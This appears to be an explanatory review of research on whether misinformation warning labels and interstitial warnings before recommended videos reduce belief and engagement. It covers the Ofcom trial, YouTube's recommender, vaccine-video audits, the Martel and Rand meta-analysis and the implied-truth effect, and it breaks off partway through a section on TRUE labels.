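# Warning labels before harmful recommended videos: do they reduce engagement or backfire?

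## How warnings and recommended videos work, and what studies measure

A fore-warning is a notice that viewers see before content starts, so they can decide whether to watch it. Video platforms use fore-warnings for material that is legal but may mislead or upset people. Much of what people watch on these platforms comes from a recommender system, the software that chooses which videos to offer each person, so a fore-warning often appears before a video the viewer didn't ask for.

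In a trial from March 2022, the research agency Kantar Public built a mock video platform for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and showed 2,401 adults six clips in random order. A clip of misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines might follow one about vegan matcha pancakes. In three of the four groups, a notice filled the screen before the vaccine clip, and participants had to choose between watching the clip and skipping it. Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Ofcom online trials* that one group's notice read "This video contains misinformation."

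Researchers disagree about what warning labels do. Some hold that labels make people believe and share the labelled item less, as intended. Others argue that labelling some items makes the unlabelled ones look checked, which they call the implied-truth effect. Still others expect labels to attract people through curiosity or reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. Most of the evidence comes from labels beside news headlines, which don't play automatically as recommended videos can.

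### Where a warning sits, what it claims and who issues it

A warning shown before a video can stop the viewer from watching it. It is usually an interstitial, a screen that covers the video until the viewer presses a button or a timer runs out. A label beside the video, such as a banner under the player, lets it keep playing, and the viewer may notice the label late or not at all. A correction shown after the video can still change what the viewer believes or shares, but it cannot prevent the view. In *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025) reviewed research up to 2024 and found warnings in the form of labels, symbols, pop-ups and browser extensions.

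A notice's wording matters as much as its position, because different wordings make different claims. A notice can call an item false, say only that somebody disputes it, or avoid the question of truth. The generic notice in the Kantar trial read "This video may contain sensitive material", which could apply equally to a video of a street fight or a false claim about vaccines. Another version told participants that other viewers had reported the material as sensitive. Psychologists call this social proof, which means influencing people by showing them what others did. Only the misinformation wording gave participants a direct reason to doubt what the vaccine clip said, so any effect of the vaguer notices on behaviour did not come from a claim about vaccines.

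A warning may come from the platform, a fact-checking organisation, users whose reports trigger it, or an outside developer whose browser extension labels other companies' pages. Viewers may not trust all of these equally. Zubairu and colleagues point out that people who consider a warning biased can come to distrust the warning system as well as the content, and that the usual questions about trust do not separate these two kinds of distrust.

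### How a recommender picks the next video

YouTube has billions of videos and cannot score every one for each viewer, so a retrieval model first picks out candidates. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, which Google DeepMind and YouTube built from a large language model and put into production. The model represents each video by a short code, derived from the video's content and from which videos people tend to watch together. It takes as input a person's watch history as a sequence of these codes, along with details such as the channel and how much of each video the person watched. It then generates codes for videos the person is likely to engage with next.

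Engineers train the model on videos that users clicked in the past. For each click the training procedure minimises

−r(user, video) × log P(video | context, history),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the video the user did click, and r is a reward that the engineers designed to reflect how good that click was for the user. Raising P for a high-reward click lowers the total more than raising it for a low-reward one. Clicks that score well on r therefore shape the model most.

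A ranking model then orders the candidates. According to *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), YouTube's ranking model for the page where a video plays uses the candidate video, the video now playing and the viewer's watch history. Improvement to this model was measured by "satisfied engagement", and a rise of 0.80 per cent on that page counted as substantial at YouTube's scale.

Neither stage has to judge whether a video is true. YouTube removes some videos under its medical misinformation rules, but a false video that stays up competes with the others on predicted engagement. A warning could also affect later recommendations, although none of these papers tests this. The model learns from clicks and watch time, so it would get no click to learn from if the notice made a viewer skip the video. If the notice made the viewer curious instead, they would click and might watch for a long time.

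Recommendations appear in several places. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, collected them from the homepage, the search results, the sidebar next to a playing video, and autoplay, which loads another video when the current one ends. It is uncertain how much viewing these recommendations produce. The usual figure is 70 per cent, which Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) repeat in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, but it comes from a YouTube executive's statement in January 2018.

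Auto-play starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, whereas someone looking at a page of headlines has to choose what to read next. Ofcom's *Default effects and alert messages* (2023) notes that YouTube turns auto-play on by default for adults. It also describes the version on BitChute, another video site, where a ring shrinks on the screen and the viewer must press "Click to cancel" before it vanishes.

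An interstitial can give viewers back the choice of whether to watch a recommended video. The Kantar notice was an active-choice alert, which required the participant to press watch or skip before anything else happened. A platform could instead add a countdown, after which either the video plays or the viewer is moved to the next one. Ofcom later tested both defaults with a five-second delay. The default can determine whether an inattentive viewer is shown the harmful video, even when the wording of the warning is the same.

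### What studies measure

Studies of warnings measure beliefs and intentions as well as acts of engagement. To measure belief, researchers usually ask participants to rate how accurate an item seems, with or without a warning. Intention to share is also self-reported, and in some experiments people answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether they would post the item. Studies with a working video player can instead record behaviour, such as whether a person skips a video, how many seconds they watch, and whether they like, dislike, share, comment on or report it.

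A warning can affect one of these outcomes without affecting another. A viewer can accept that a video is false and still watch it because it looks entertaining. A viewer who skips it never hears the claim, so their beliefs about vaccines stay the same. People also share videos to mock or rebut them. Zubairu and colleagues add that what people say they would share may not match what they share on a real platform, and that long attention to a warning can come from confusion as easily as from careful thought. They attribute part of the dispute over whether warnings work to a lack of common measures.

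Skip rates also depend on how a study defines skipping. Ratajczak and colleagues counted a participant as skipping a harmful video if they pressed skip at the notice or at any point during the video. Someone who watched two minutes of a three-minute vaccine clip was therefore counted the same as someone who saw none of it, even though their exposure to false claims was very different.

A warning can raise average watch time without making anyone watch for longer, because it can change who watches. Suppose 100 people see a video without a warning. Half leave after 10 seconds and half stay for 60, so the average is 35 seconds and the total is 3,500. If a warning makes all the early leavers skip the video and changes nothing for the rest, the average among those who watch rises to 60 seconds, but the total falls to 3,000. In the Kantar trial, more people likewise skipped after a notice, and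 those who went on watched for longer. The loss of early leavers may not explain all of that difference, but because it can have this effect, longer viewing among the remaining audience is weak evidence of a backfire.

People have to see a video before they can like or share it, so when a warning reduces views, likes and shares fall too, even if the remaining viewers' opinions don't change. A warning can also change likes per view and likes per person offered the video in opposite directions.

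### How often YouTube leads viewers to anti-vaccine videos

How much a warning before a video could achieve depends on how often YouTube recommends harmful videos. Researchers outside the company cannot see its logs, so they run audits, in which they start from a chosen video or search and record what YouTube recommends next.

Tang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2021), in *"Down the Rabbit Hole" of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube*, ran four crawls of related videos on YouTube in November 2019. They used YouTube's programming interface, which returns related videos regardless of viewing history. Two crawls began with searches, one for phrases such as "vaccine saves lives" and the other for phrases such as "vaccine kills". The other two began with anti-vaccine videos, as if the viewer had followed a link from another site. One of these started from 16 conspiracy videos and the other from 8 videos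 of self-styled experts. The researchers followed six related videos from each video, three levels deep, and coded the results by hand.

| Starting point | Videos found | About vaccines | Anti-vaccine | Anti-vaccine share of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine search | 283 | 41 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Anti-vaccine search | 354 | 40 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Conspiracy videos | 483 | 70 | 36 | 7.5% |
| Anti-vaccine "experts" | 551 | 40 | 25 | 4.5% |

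Searching led mostly to pro-vaccine videos, even when people typed phrases hostile to vaccines. But when the starting point was an anti-vaccine video, more than half of the videos about vaccines opposed them. In the two networks that started this way, the odds of a link to another anti-vaccine video were roughly 12 and 28 times as high for anti-vaccine videos as for other videos, although the margins of error are very wide.

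Tang and colleagues also conclude that pro-vaccine videos often lead to anti-vaccine ones. This conclusion is uncertain because their analysis ignored the direction of links, so a pro-vaccine video may count as leading to an anti-vaccine one merely because the anti-vaccine video recommended it. The totals also probably include the 24 starting videos. If all of those counted as anti-vaccine, the anti-vaccine shares among newly found videos would drop to about 4 and 3 per cent.

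*Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2023) examined the recommendations shown to real people with their own viewing histories. Between December 2021 and August 2022, the researchers recruited 33 people from the World Health Organization's training for public health professionals and the wider UN system, and 80 workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Everyone opened the same 38-second WHO clip on vaccine side effects and tried to reach an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible, using only YouTube's recommendations. After five steps, 29 of the 33 people in the WHO and UN group and 64 of the 80 Mechanical Turk workers had not found one. Anti-vaccine videos made up less than 6 per cent of recommendations at every step. In the WHO and UN group, the pro-vaccine share rose from about 22 to about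 40 per cent as people clicked on.

Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from that low figure. An automatic classifier labelled the 27,074 recommendations, and it was 72 per cent accurate on a test set of only 37 videos. Because so few recommendations were labelled anti-vaccine, errors at that rate could mean the true share is much higher or lower. For example, one of the "irrelevant" videos recommended most often to the Mechanical Turk group was about excess deaths and athletes who die suddenly, a favourite theme of anti-vaccine campaigners, and it may have been mislabelled. The more important limitation is that the study used a single starting video, a WHO clip, which is about as far from an anti-vaccine video as a vaccine video can be. Ng and colleagues suggest that later studies start from an anti-vaccine video.

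The two audits conflict less than their summaries suggest. The 51 and 63 per cent figures from the 2019 crawls are shares of the videos about vaccines, whereas the 6 per cent ceiling is a share of all recommended videos. Measured the same way as the ceiling, the figures for the crawls that started from anti-vaccine videos are 4.5 and 7.5 per cent, which are close to it. The main disagreement is over method. Ng and colleagues compared their human participants' recommendations with those from the programming interface and from browsers without any history. Within ten steps, about 90 per cent of the videos from both the interface and the browsers were irrelevant, but the participants' recommendations did not drift in this way. If the interface is such a poor substitute for a person, the 2019 crawls show recommendations that few real viewers would get. Activity outside YouTube may also affect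 recommendations. In preliminary results from 100 automated browsers, Chouaki and colleagues found that visiting false news articles made YouTube's recommendations slightly more similar to known false claims, though only where the browser allowed tracking.

*Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content* (Tizzani and Mejova, 2026) followed 7,213 English-language YouTube videos from November 2024 to May 2025 and could classify 6,074 of them. About 23 per cent leaned against vaccination. Strongly anti-vaccine videos had a median of 1,065 views, against 135 for strongly pro-vaccine ones, and drew almost three times as many likes per view. They also reached 90 per cent of their views in 18 days, compared with 32 for strongly pro-vaccine videos, although adjusting for total views removes part of that gap. Over the same months, 243 of the 7,213 videos (3.4 per cent) became unavailable, some because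 YouTube took them down and others because their uploaders made them private. The median time from upload to disappearance was 14 days, and a warning that took as long to appear would miss most of the audience.

Tizzani and Mejova state that they did not observe recommendation paths, so their study is not an audit of recommendations. Their results are equally consistent with a system that promotes whatever earns engagement and with keen audiences who find the videos through subscriptions or links. The sample also leaves out videos under a minute long, which people often watch in an endless feed. Tizzani and Mejova cite a search audit by Jung and colleagues that found Covid-19 misinformation in 31.5 per cent of top-ten results, a much worse result for search than the 2019 crawls gave.

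YouTube has also changed its rules since then, phasing out its stricter pandemic policies in 2023. None of the three vaccine studies measured what YouTube now recommends to people who already watch anti-vaccine videos, who would probably see a fore-warning most often. Based on the 2022 evidence, someone who starts from a mainstream health clip would seldom see one.

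## The case that warning labels reduce belief and sharing

Cameron Martel and David Rand, two researchers at MIT, make the most developed case for warning labels. They argue that labeling a false post makes most people, including those who distrust fact-checkers, believe it less and share it less. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*. Psychologists had studied corrections shown after a false claim far more than labels shown with it, but the existing label studies mostly found that labels reduced belief and sharing. How much a label helped depended on its design and the post's content. Labels generally worked across political parties and other demographic groups.

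According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a brief on the pair's later research, a fairly small group of people sees most of the false news online. In the United States, conservatives share more of it than liberals do and trust fact-checkers less. If labels persuaded only people who already trusted fact-checkers, they could reduce belief and sharing on average in an experiment and still fail with the people who see the most false news.

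### The 2024 meta-analysis

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested whether that happens. They first asked 1,000 people eight questions about their trust in fact-checkers and confirmed that the answers predicted who chose to see warning labels in a later task. Republicans were less trusting than Democrats. The gap was wider among people with more news knowledge and stronger analytic thinking, so distrust of fact-checkers doesn't come only from knowing little about the news.

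Martel and Rand then combined 21 experiments, run in 2021 and 2022, with 14,133 participants, all in the United States. Each participant rated between 12 and 36 news posts, some true and some false. Some participants, chosen at random, saw no labels, and the rest saw labels on a high proportion of the false posts. Ten of the experiments asked how accurate each headline was, and 11 asked how likely the participant would be to share it. They spread 16 of the experiments across eight recruitment services, so the results don't depend on one pool of paid survey-takers.

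| Fall caused by labels | All participants | People who most distrust fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share false headlines | 24.7% | 16.7% |

These reductions are relative. If people who saw no labels were willing to share 20 out of every 100 false headlines, the average reduction would lower that number to about 15. Among the most distrustful people, it would fall from 20 to about 17.

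Distrust of fact-checkers weakened the effect on belief more than the effect on sharing. The most distrustful people showed a little under half of the average fall in belief, but about two-thirds of the average fall in sharing. An earlier version of the analysis, with 15,983 participants, found no evidence that trust changed the effect on sharing (Martel 2023, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*). Some people may therefore not share a labelled post even though the label hasn't changed their minds about it.

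Martel and Rand suggest that labels may work on people who distrust fact-checkers because sharing false news can damage a person's reputation, and sharing something already labeled "false" could damage it more. They also suggest that someone can doubt fact-checkers in general and still accept that a particular headline is false, and that some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly because their party's leaders do. The 21 experiments don't show which explanation is right. Rand discloses in the *Nature Human Behaviour* article that gifts from Meta and Google have funded other work of his, so results from other research groups also matter here.

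### Why a label might work

A label could inform readers that somebody checked the claim and found it false. It could also make people stop and think, as any notice might, when they would otherwise scroll and share quickly out of habit. Or it could suggest that other people disapprove of the post and of anyone who passes it on. If labels work by making people pause, a simple reminder to think about accuracy should work about as well, while telling people how others behave should be enough if labels work by signaling disapproval.

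In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026) compared warning labels with other interventions. Warning labels and media literacy tips substantially improved the quality of the news that people chose to share. Social norm cues had a fairly modest effect, and accuracy reminders had only a slight one.

They also used a drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a running total of evidence. In each brief moment the total x changes by

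dx = v dt + s dW,

where v is the push that comes from the content of the post and s dW is random noise. The total starts at a point z. The person shares the post if x reaches an upper limit a, and doesn't share it if x falls to zero. A person with a strong initial leaning starts close to one of the limits, while a cautious person has limits that are far apart and so needs more evidence before deciding. Researchers can estimate these quantities separately from people's choices and how long they take.

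Gollwitzer and colleagues found that labels changed people's initial leaning, while literacy tips worked later in the decision, by improving how people processed the content and making them more cautious. Labels therefore seem to turn people against a post before they have weighed its content. This is evidence against the idea that labels work mainly by making people pause, since pausing should make people more cautious. It doesn't show whether labels work by informing people or by signaling norms, because either could affect someone's first inclination.

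Experiments on false cancer cures give some reason to think that information matters more than norms. In *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media*, Lazard, Lake and colleagues (2026) showed 1,051 US adults two false posts, one promoting the fruit soursop as a stronger cure than chemotherapy. About half saw a label on each post with the number of people who had flagged it as false and potentially harmful. People were about as willing to flag a post when the label gave 7 or 8 earlier flags as when it gave 47 or 48. This isn't a clean test of norms, because the number of flags needed to remove a post also changed, from 10 to 50, so both groups saw posts close to removal.

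The reasons people gave are more informative. Of those who saw no labels, 41 per cent said they would share at least one of the posts because it was interesting, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw labels. The proportion who would act against a post because it could be false rose from 47 per cent without labels to 61 per cent with them. Guilt and a sense of personal responsibility, which a social norm might be expected to strengthen, hardly changed.

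All of these labels appeared on or beside posts that people could see immediately. Interruption could matter more for an interstitial warning before a video than for a label next to a headline.

### Likes, comments and shares

Martel and Rand's experiments measured willingness to share but no other form of engagement. In *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, Lim and Perrault (2024) separately measured intentions to like, comment and share. They told 200 American Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a social media feed that an automated fact-checker was monitoring. Each person saw four false political headlines, two of them labelled "This post may be false", and indicated whether they would like, comment on or share each one.

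Only commenting fell by a statistically significant amount, from 25 to 20 per cent of posts. Liking stayed about the same. Lim and Perrault also say in their abstract that labels suppressed sharing, but that result was not statistically significant (p = .077). Based on the sharing rates, there were about 10 shares from the 400 labelled posts shown across all participants and 15 from the 400 unlabelled ones. That would be a fall of a third, which is larger than Martel and Rand's average, but the difference is only about five shares.

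Lazard and colleagues found a different pattern in their survey of 1,051 people, and again in a later trial. In *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, Lazard, Avendaño-Galdamez and colleagues (2026) had 294 people who had cancer or had cared for someone with it use a mock social media platform in five sessions over two weeks. Each session's feed had 80 posts, including two with false claims about cancer. One group saw no labels. A second saw a label stating that the post had been flagged as false and potentially harmful, with an invitation to report it. A third saw the same label with a count of earlier flags.

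The table shows how each form of engagement changed between unlabelled and labelled posts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change, and the last row gives results for the label without a count.

| Experiment and measure | Liking | Commenting | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political headlines: percentage of posts | 7.5 → 8.0 | 25 → 20* | 3.8 → 2.5 |
| Cancer survey: willingness from 1 to 5 | 2.00 → 1.55* | 1.88 → 1.76 | 1.94 → 1.53* |
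| Cancer trial: willingness from 1 to 5 | 2.34 → 1.44* | 2.53 → 2.32 | 2.33 → 1.57* |

The cancer labels were more forceful than Lim and Perrault's "may be false", which could explain why they reduced liking. They also included a request to report the post, which gave people an alternative to liking it. In the survey, participants who saw labels also learned that the platform removed posts after enough flags, so the fall can't be attributed to the label alone. But in the trial, the group that saw the plain label had no removal policy and was still less willing to like or share the posts.

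On the trial's mock feed, people liked 10 per cent of the false posts without labels, 1 per cent of those with the plain label and 3 per cent of those with a count of flags. Likes were rare, so the effects of the two labels could differ by more than these figures suggest, and the size of the fall varied between sessions. The labels also led people to flag more posts, from 12 per cent without a label to 26 per cent with the plain label and 38 per cent with the count.

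Labels changed what people would say in comments more than how many would comment. In the survey, the proportion who would comment in agreement with a false post fell from 26 to 13 per cent when it had a label, while the proportion who would comment to disagree rose from 18 to 28 per cent. If a platform's recommender treated every comment as a sign of interest, a label could turn the discussion against a post without reducing how often it was recommended.

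### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Labels that plainly call something false or manipulated tend to have larger effects than vaguer ones. In the first experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), the label "Manipulated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.27 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. "False" lowered it by 0.23 and "AI-Generated" by 0.14, though the difference between these two could be due to chance.

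During the 2020 US elections, Twitter used the more cautious wording "This claim has been disputed". Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, tested this wording on 318 people and found that it didn't lower any group's belief in fake news. It reduced sharing among Democrats and Independents but not among Republicans. Bingbing Zhang, of the University of Iowa, tested two types of Twitter label on a false post about immigration and found no direct effect on how credible people found the post or whether they intended to share it.

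Labels may have less effect on committed partisans. Dohle, Kelm and Ryba (2026), in *Believing and disseminating fake news*, found only limited effects in an experiment with 455 political partisans. Effects were larger in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), where "false" labels lowered accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points and willingness to share them by 0.52. Gollwitzer and colleagues found that labels worked about as well whether or not a story was sensational, believable or in line with the reader's politics.

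Martel and Rand's averages still stand despite the studies with weak results, because those studies are much smaller and several tested cautious wording or a narrow topic. But they suggest that a fall of about a quarter is too much to expect from a vague label on a post that partisans want to believe.

Adding an explanation can make a label less effective. In the second part of their experiment, Lim and Perrault showed the same 200 people more false posts, with labels that gave a reason for the warning. One label said that users had reported many similar posts as false, another that users had reported many posts by the same account, and a third that the post was spreading widely and very quickly. People chose to share 7.5 per cent of posts with the third label, and 11 per cent when the posts suited their politics. They shared 4.3 and 4.5 per cent of posts with the other two labels, and 2.5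 per cent with the plain "may be false" label.

Lim and Perrault suggest that people may have taken rapid spread as a sign of breaking news or popularity. The result doesn't show that the label increased sharing compared with no label, since this part of the experiment had no unlabelled false posts. But it is a reason for platforms to use explanations that give people grounds to doubt the claim. How fast a post spreads may help software detect misinformation, but readers can learn very little from it about whether the post is true.

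On average, warnings from different sources reduce belief by similar amounts. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 US users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, half of them false. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, every false post carried a label from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Labels from all four sources reduced trust in the false posts, by between 0.10 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. AI labels had the largest effect, but the differences between sources were no longer significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. The labels reduced sharing by less, and the reduction from other users' labels wasn't clearly different from zero. *Trust the crowd* (2026) similarly reports that fact-checks from ordinary users reduced confidence in false claims about homelessness as much as those from experts.

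The differences between label sources were larger among people who distrusted news organisations. For them, labels from AI lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for labels from fact-checkers and 0.20 for labels from other users. The platform's own labels had no significant effect. These results fit Martel and Rand's finding that fact-checkers' labels still work on distrustful people, but less well. They also suggest that a platform could reach some of those people better by changing who issues the warning, although this is a single experiment and attitudes to AI may have changed since Horne ran it in May 2023.

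### How long the effect lasts

In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) tested a warning much like those platforms show before videos. In February 2019 they recruited Mechanical Turk workers for two sessions two weeks apart, and 418 people completed both. In the first session, each person rated 15 headlines, three of which Grady had made up. For one group, a warning covered each false headline until the person clicked to acknowledge it. A second group saw the warning directly under the headline. The third group learned that a headline was false only after rating it, so their first ratings measure belief without a warning.

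The warnings had a strong effect at first. On a five-point scale, people who saw the warning before the headline rated false stories that suited their politics about 1.3 points lower than people who hadn't yet seen a warning. The difference was about 0.7 points for stories that went against their politics. Placing the warning before the headline wasn't significantly better than placing it underneath.

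Two weeks later, participants rated the false headlines again without any warnings. The difference between those who had seen the warning first and those who had seen it after rating had shrunk to 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. But those who had seen the warning first believed the headlines slightly less, by 0.29 points, than those who had seen it underneath. When asked for a final verdict, participants judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories true, even though the researchers had told everyone that all three were false.

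Psychologists call this kind of change a sleeper effect. People remember a claim but no longer connect it with the reason to doubt it. That connection can be weak from the start. Soon after seeing the posts in Horne's experiment, participants correctly recalled only about 60 per cent of the headlines that had carried labels. In Grady and colleagues' study, people in the group warned beforehand were more likely to believe a false headline after two weeks if they remembered having seen it, perhaps because familiarity made it seem true.

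Every group in Grady and colleagues' study received a warning, so their second session can't show whether the warnings had stopped working or all still had some effect. In their *Online Supplemental Materials*, they reanalysed an earlier experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand that included a group with no warning. The warning in that experiment had a modest effect at first, but after a week people who had seen it no longer differed from people who hadn't. Together, the two studies make it likely that most of a single warning's effect on belief disappears within weeks.

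In Lazard and colleagues' more recent two-week trial, participants saw new false posts in each session, and the two treatment groups saw labels every time. The labels increased flagging across all five sessions, so people didn't seem to start ignoring them as they became familiar. The trial didn't test what participants believed about old posts once the labels had gone.

A short-lived effect can still prevent sharing, since people often decide whether to share something soon after they see it. It gives less protection if a recommender later offers another video with the same claim and no warning, because viewers may well have forgotten why they doubted the claim the first time.

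### Hypothetical sharing and heavy labelling

In most of these experiments, people said what they would share but didn't share anything. Mock platforms do record behaviour, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that they are still artificial because participants know they are in a study. Someone who sees a "false" label in a survey can easily guess which answer looks responsible. Sharing is also uncommon to begin with. Horne scored willingness to share from −4 to 4, and people who saw no labels averaged −3.26 for false posts, so labels had little room to lower the score.

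Stated intentions may still be useful evidence, since Lim and Perrault cite an earlier study in which people's willingness to share political news in surveys correlated with actual sharing on Twitter. But that correlation doesn't mean that a 25 per cent fall in intentions would produce a 25 per cent fall in sharing. The fall in likes in Lazard and colleagues' trial is better evidence because participants used a working feed, though they knew it was part of a study. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on a live platform, X, where posts received fewer reposts, likes, replies and views after users' fact-checking notes appeared on them. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size.

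A second objection is that the experiments labelled a much larger share of false posts than real platforms do. Martel and Rand labelled a high proportion of them. Horne labelled all the false posts studied, as did Grady and colleagues and Lazard and colleagues. Because many false posts on real platforms have no label, total sharing of false posts would fall by much less than 24.7 per cent, even if each label reduced sharing by that full amount. It could fall less still if, as Pennycook and colleagues argue, unlabelled posts gain credibility.

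High coverage could also change how people respond to each label. People who see a warning on nearly every false post may learn to rely on warnings, while people who rarely see one might overlook it or find it more striking. Participants in Lazard and colleagues' trial liked labelled posts less often even though only 2 of the 80 posts in each feed had labels. But those two were the only posts in the feed with false cancer claims, so the trial can't show how people would respond to a labelled post surrounded by similar, unlabelled claims.

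## The case that labels make unlabelled content more credible

When a platform labels some false posts, most posts people see still carry no label, so labels could do harm if they change how people judge the rest of the feed. A post may have no label because no fact-checker has looked at it, which is no reason to trust it, or because a fact-checker looked and found nothing wrong, which is a good reason to trust it. Platforms rarely mark posts that have passed a check, so readers can't tell which explanation applies. Anyone who thinks some unlabelled posts have passed should therefore trust all of them slightly more than if the platform had no labels.

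Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and tested it in two experiments. They think it matters because inventing a false story is much easier than debunking one, so most false stories will never carry a label. Delays make the problem worse. According to an email leaked in 2017, Facebook took more than three days to add a "disputed" tag after fact-checkers had disputed an article. Fact-checkers also tend to reserve warnings for outright fabrications, so slanted accounts of real events and conspiracy theories built from true facts could gain credibility from the labels on cruder falsehoods.

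*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights faulty reasoning in online texts. One person who tried it said the highlights might make people assume the rest of the text was fine.

### The Bayesian argument

The effect doesn't depend on people being careless. Pennycook and colleagues show this with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. A simplified version of their model needs three numbers:

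- p is how likely the reader thinks a post is to be true before looking for a label.
- c is the share of posts that the reader thinks fact-checkers have checked.
- e is the chance that a fact-checker who checks a post gets the answer wrong.

A true post gets a "false" label only if a fact-checker checks it and makes a mistake. The chance of that is ce, so the post stays unlabelled with probability 1 − ce. A false post gets a label if a fact-checker checks it and gets it right, so it stays unlabelled with probability 1 − c(1 − e). Bayes' rule then gives

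P(true | no label) = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))].

Suppose a reader thinks that 30 per cent of posts are true and that fact-checkers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how much the reader should trust an unlabelled post.

| Share of posts the reader thinks fact-checkers have checked | Chance that an unlabelled post is true |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 10% | 32% |
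| 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 59% |

For a labelled post, the chance drops to about 2 per cent whatever the value of c. In this model, perceived coverage therefore does not change the warning effect, but it greatly changes the implied-truth effect. An unlabelled post gains some credibility as long as the reader thinks that fact-checkers check some posts and are right more often than wrong.

In the formula, c is the reader's estimate, which may be far from the real share. If the estimate is correct, labels reduce the reader's average belief in false posts, because the large fall in belief for labelled posts outweighs the small rise for the others. Labels can raise average belief in false posts only if readers misjudge the system, most obviously by greatly overestimating how much fact-checkers have checked.

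### The 2017 and 2019 experiments

In July and August 2017, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 American Mechanical Turk workers to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines presented as Facebook posts. Half the headlines were false. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 US election.

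The control group rated 22.0 per cent of the false headlines as accurate. The group that saw tags rated 18.7 per cent of the tagged false headlines as accurate and 22.9 per cent of the untagged ones. Belief in true headlines, none of which had tags, rose from 53.0 to 54.2 per cent. The tags reduced belief more for false headlines that suited the participant's politics, from 25.3 to 21.0 per cent, but politics made no clear difference to the implied-truth effect.

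A rise of 0.9 percentage points is very small, but it is unlikely to be chance because the experiment collected more than 126,000 ratings. Across all the unlabelled headlines, the gain was about a third as large as the fall that the tags caused. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that both effects were small because the tag was easy to miss. When they asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5 per cent answered that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline. The change in willingness to share was very small and not significant, but participants answered that question straight after judging each headline's accuracy, which may have affected their answers.

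The 2019 experiment used a much more noticeable label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. All 1,568 participants had said they were willing to share political content on social media. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and answered only whether they would consider sharing them. According to the instructions, the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75 per cent of the headlines. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw those labels and also "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

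| Headlines that participants would consider sharing | No labels | FALSE labels only | FALSE and TRUE labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a FALSE label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a TRUE label | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only labels were "FALSE" ones, willingness to share the labelled headlines fell by 13.7 points, while willingness to share the other false headlines rose by 6.4. Pennycook and colleagues again put the implied-truth effect at roughly a third of the warning effect for true and false headlines together, but it was nearly half for false headlines alone. The missing label also raised sharing about as much as a "TRUE" label did.

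The instruction about the 75 per cent makes the implied-truth effect more likely to appear in this experiment. Participants in the group with only "FALSE" labels learned that an unlabelled headline was either unchecked or checked and found true. Those who believed this had good reason to trust the unlabelled headlines more. Of those 20 headlines, 16 were true, so the inference was wrong only for the four false ones.

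Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) write in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that the implied-truth effect persists even when the labelling policy is explained to participants. That is accurate, but the explanation in the 2019 experiment strengthened the inference. Neither experiment tested whether the effect would weaken if a platform that checks very little truthfully told its users so. Pennycook and colleagues accept that the effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

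Greater belief may not fully explain why people were more willing to share unlabelled headlines. If people share partly with their reputations in mind, a headline without a red stamp could seem safer to post when others have one, even to someone who isn't sure it is true. The 2017 experiment is therefore better evidence about belief, although its effect was much smaller.

### TRUE labels as a remedy

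If a platform labels every post its fact-checkers check, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the post. In the model, true and false posts then both stay unlabelled with probability 1 − c. This term cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the reader's belief in an unlabelled post stays at p.

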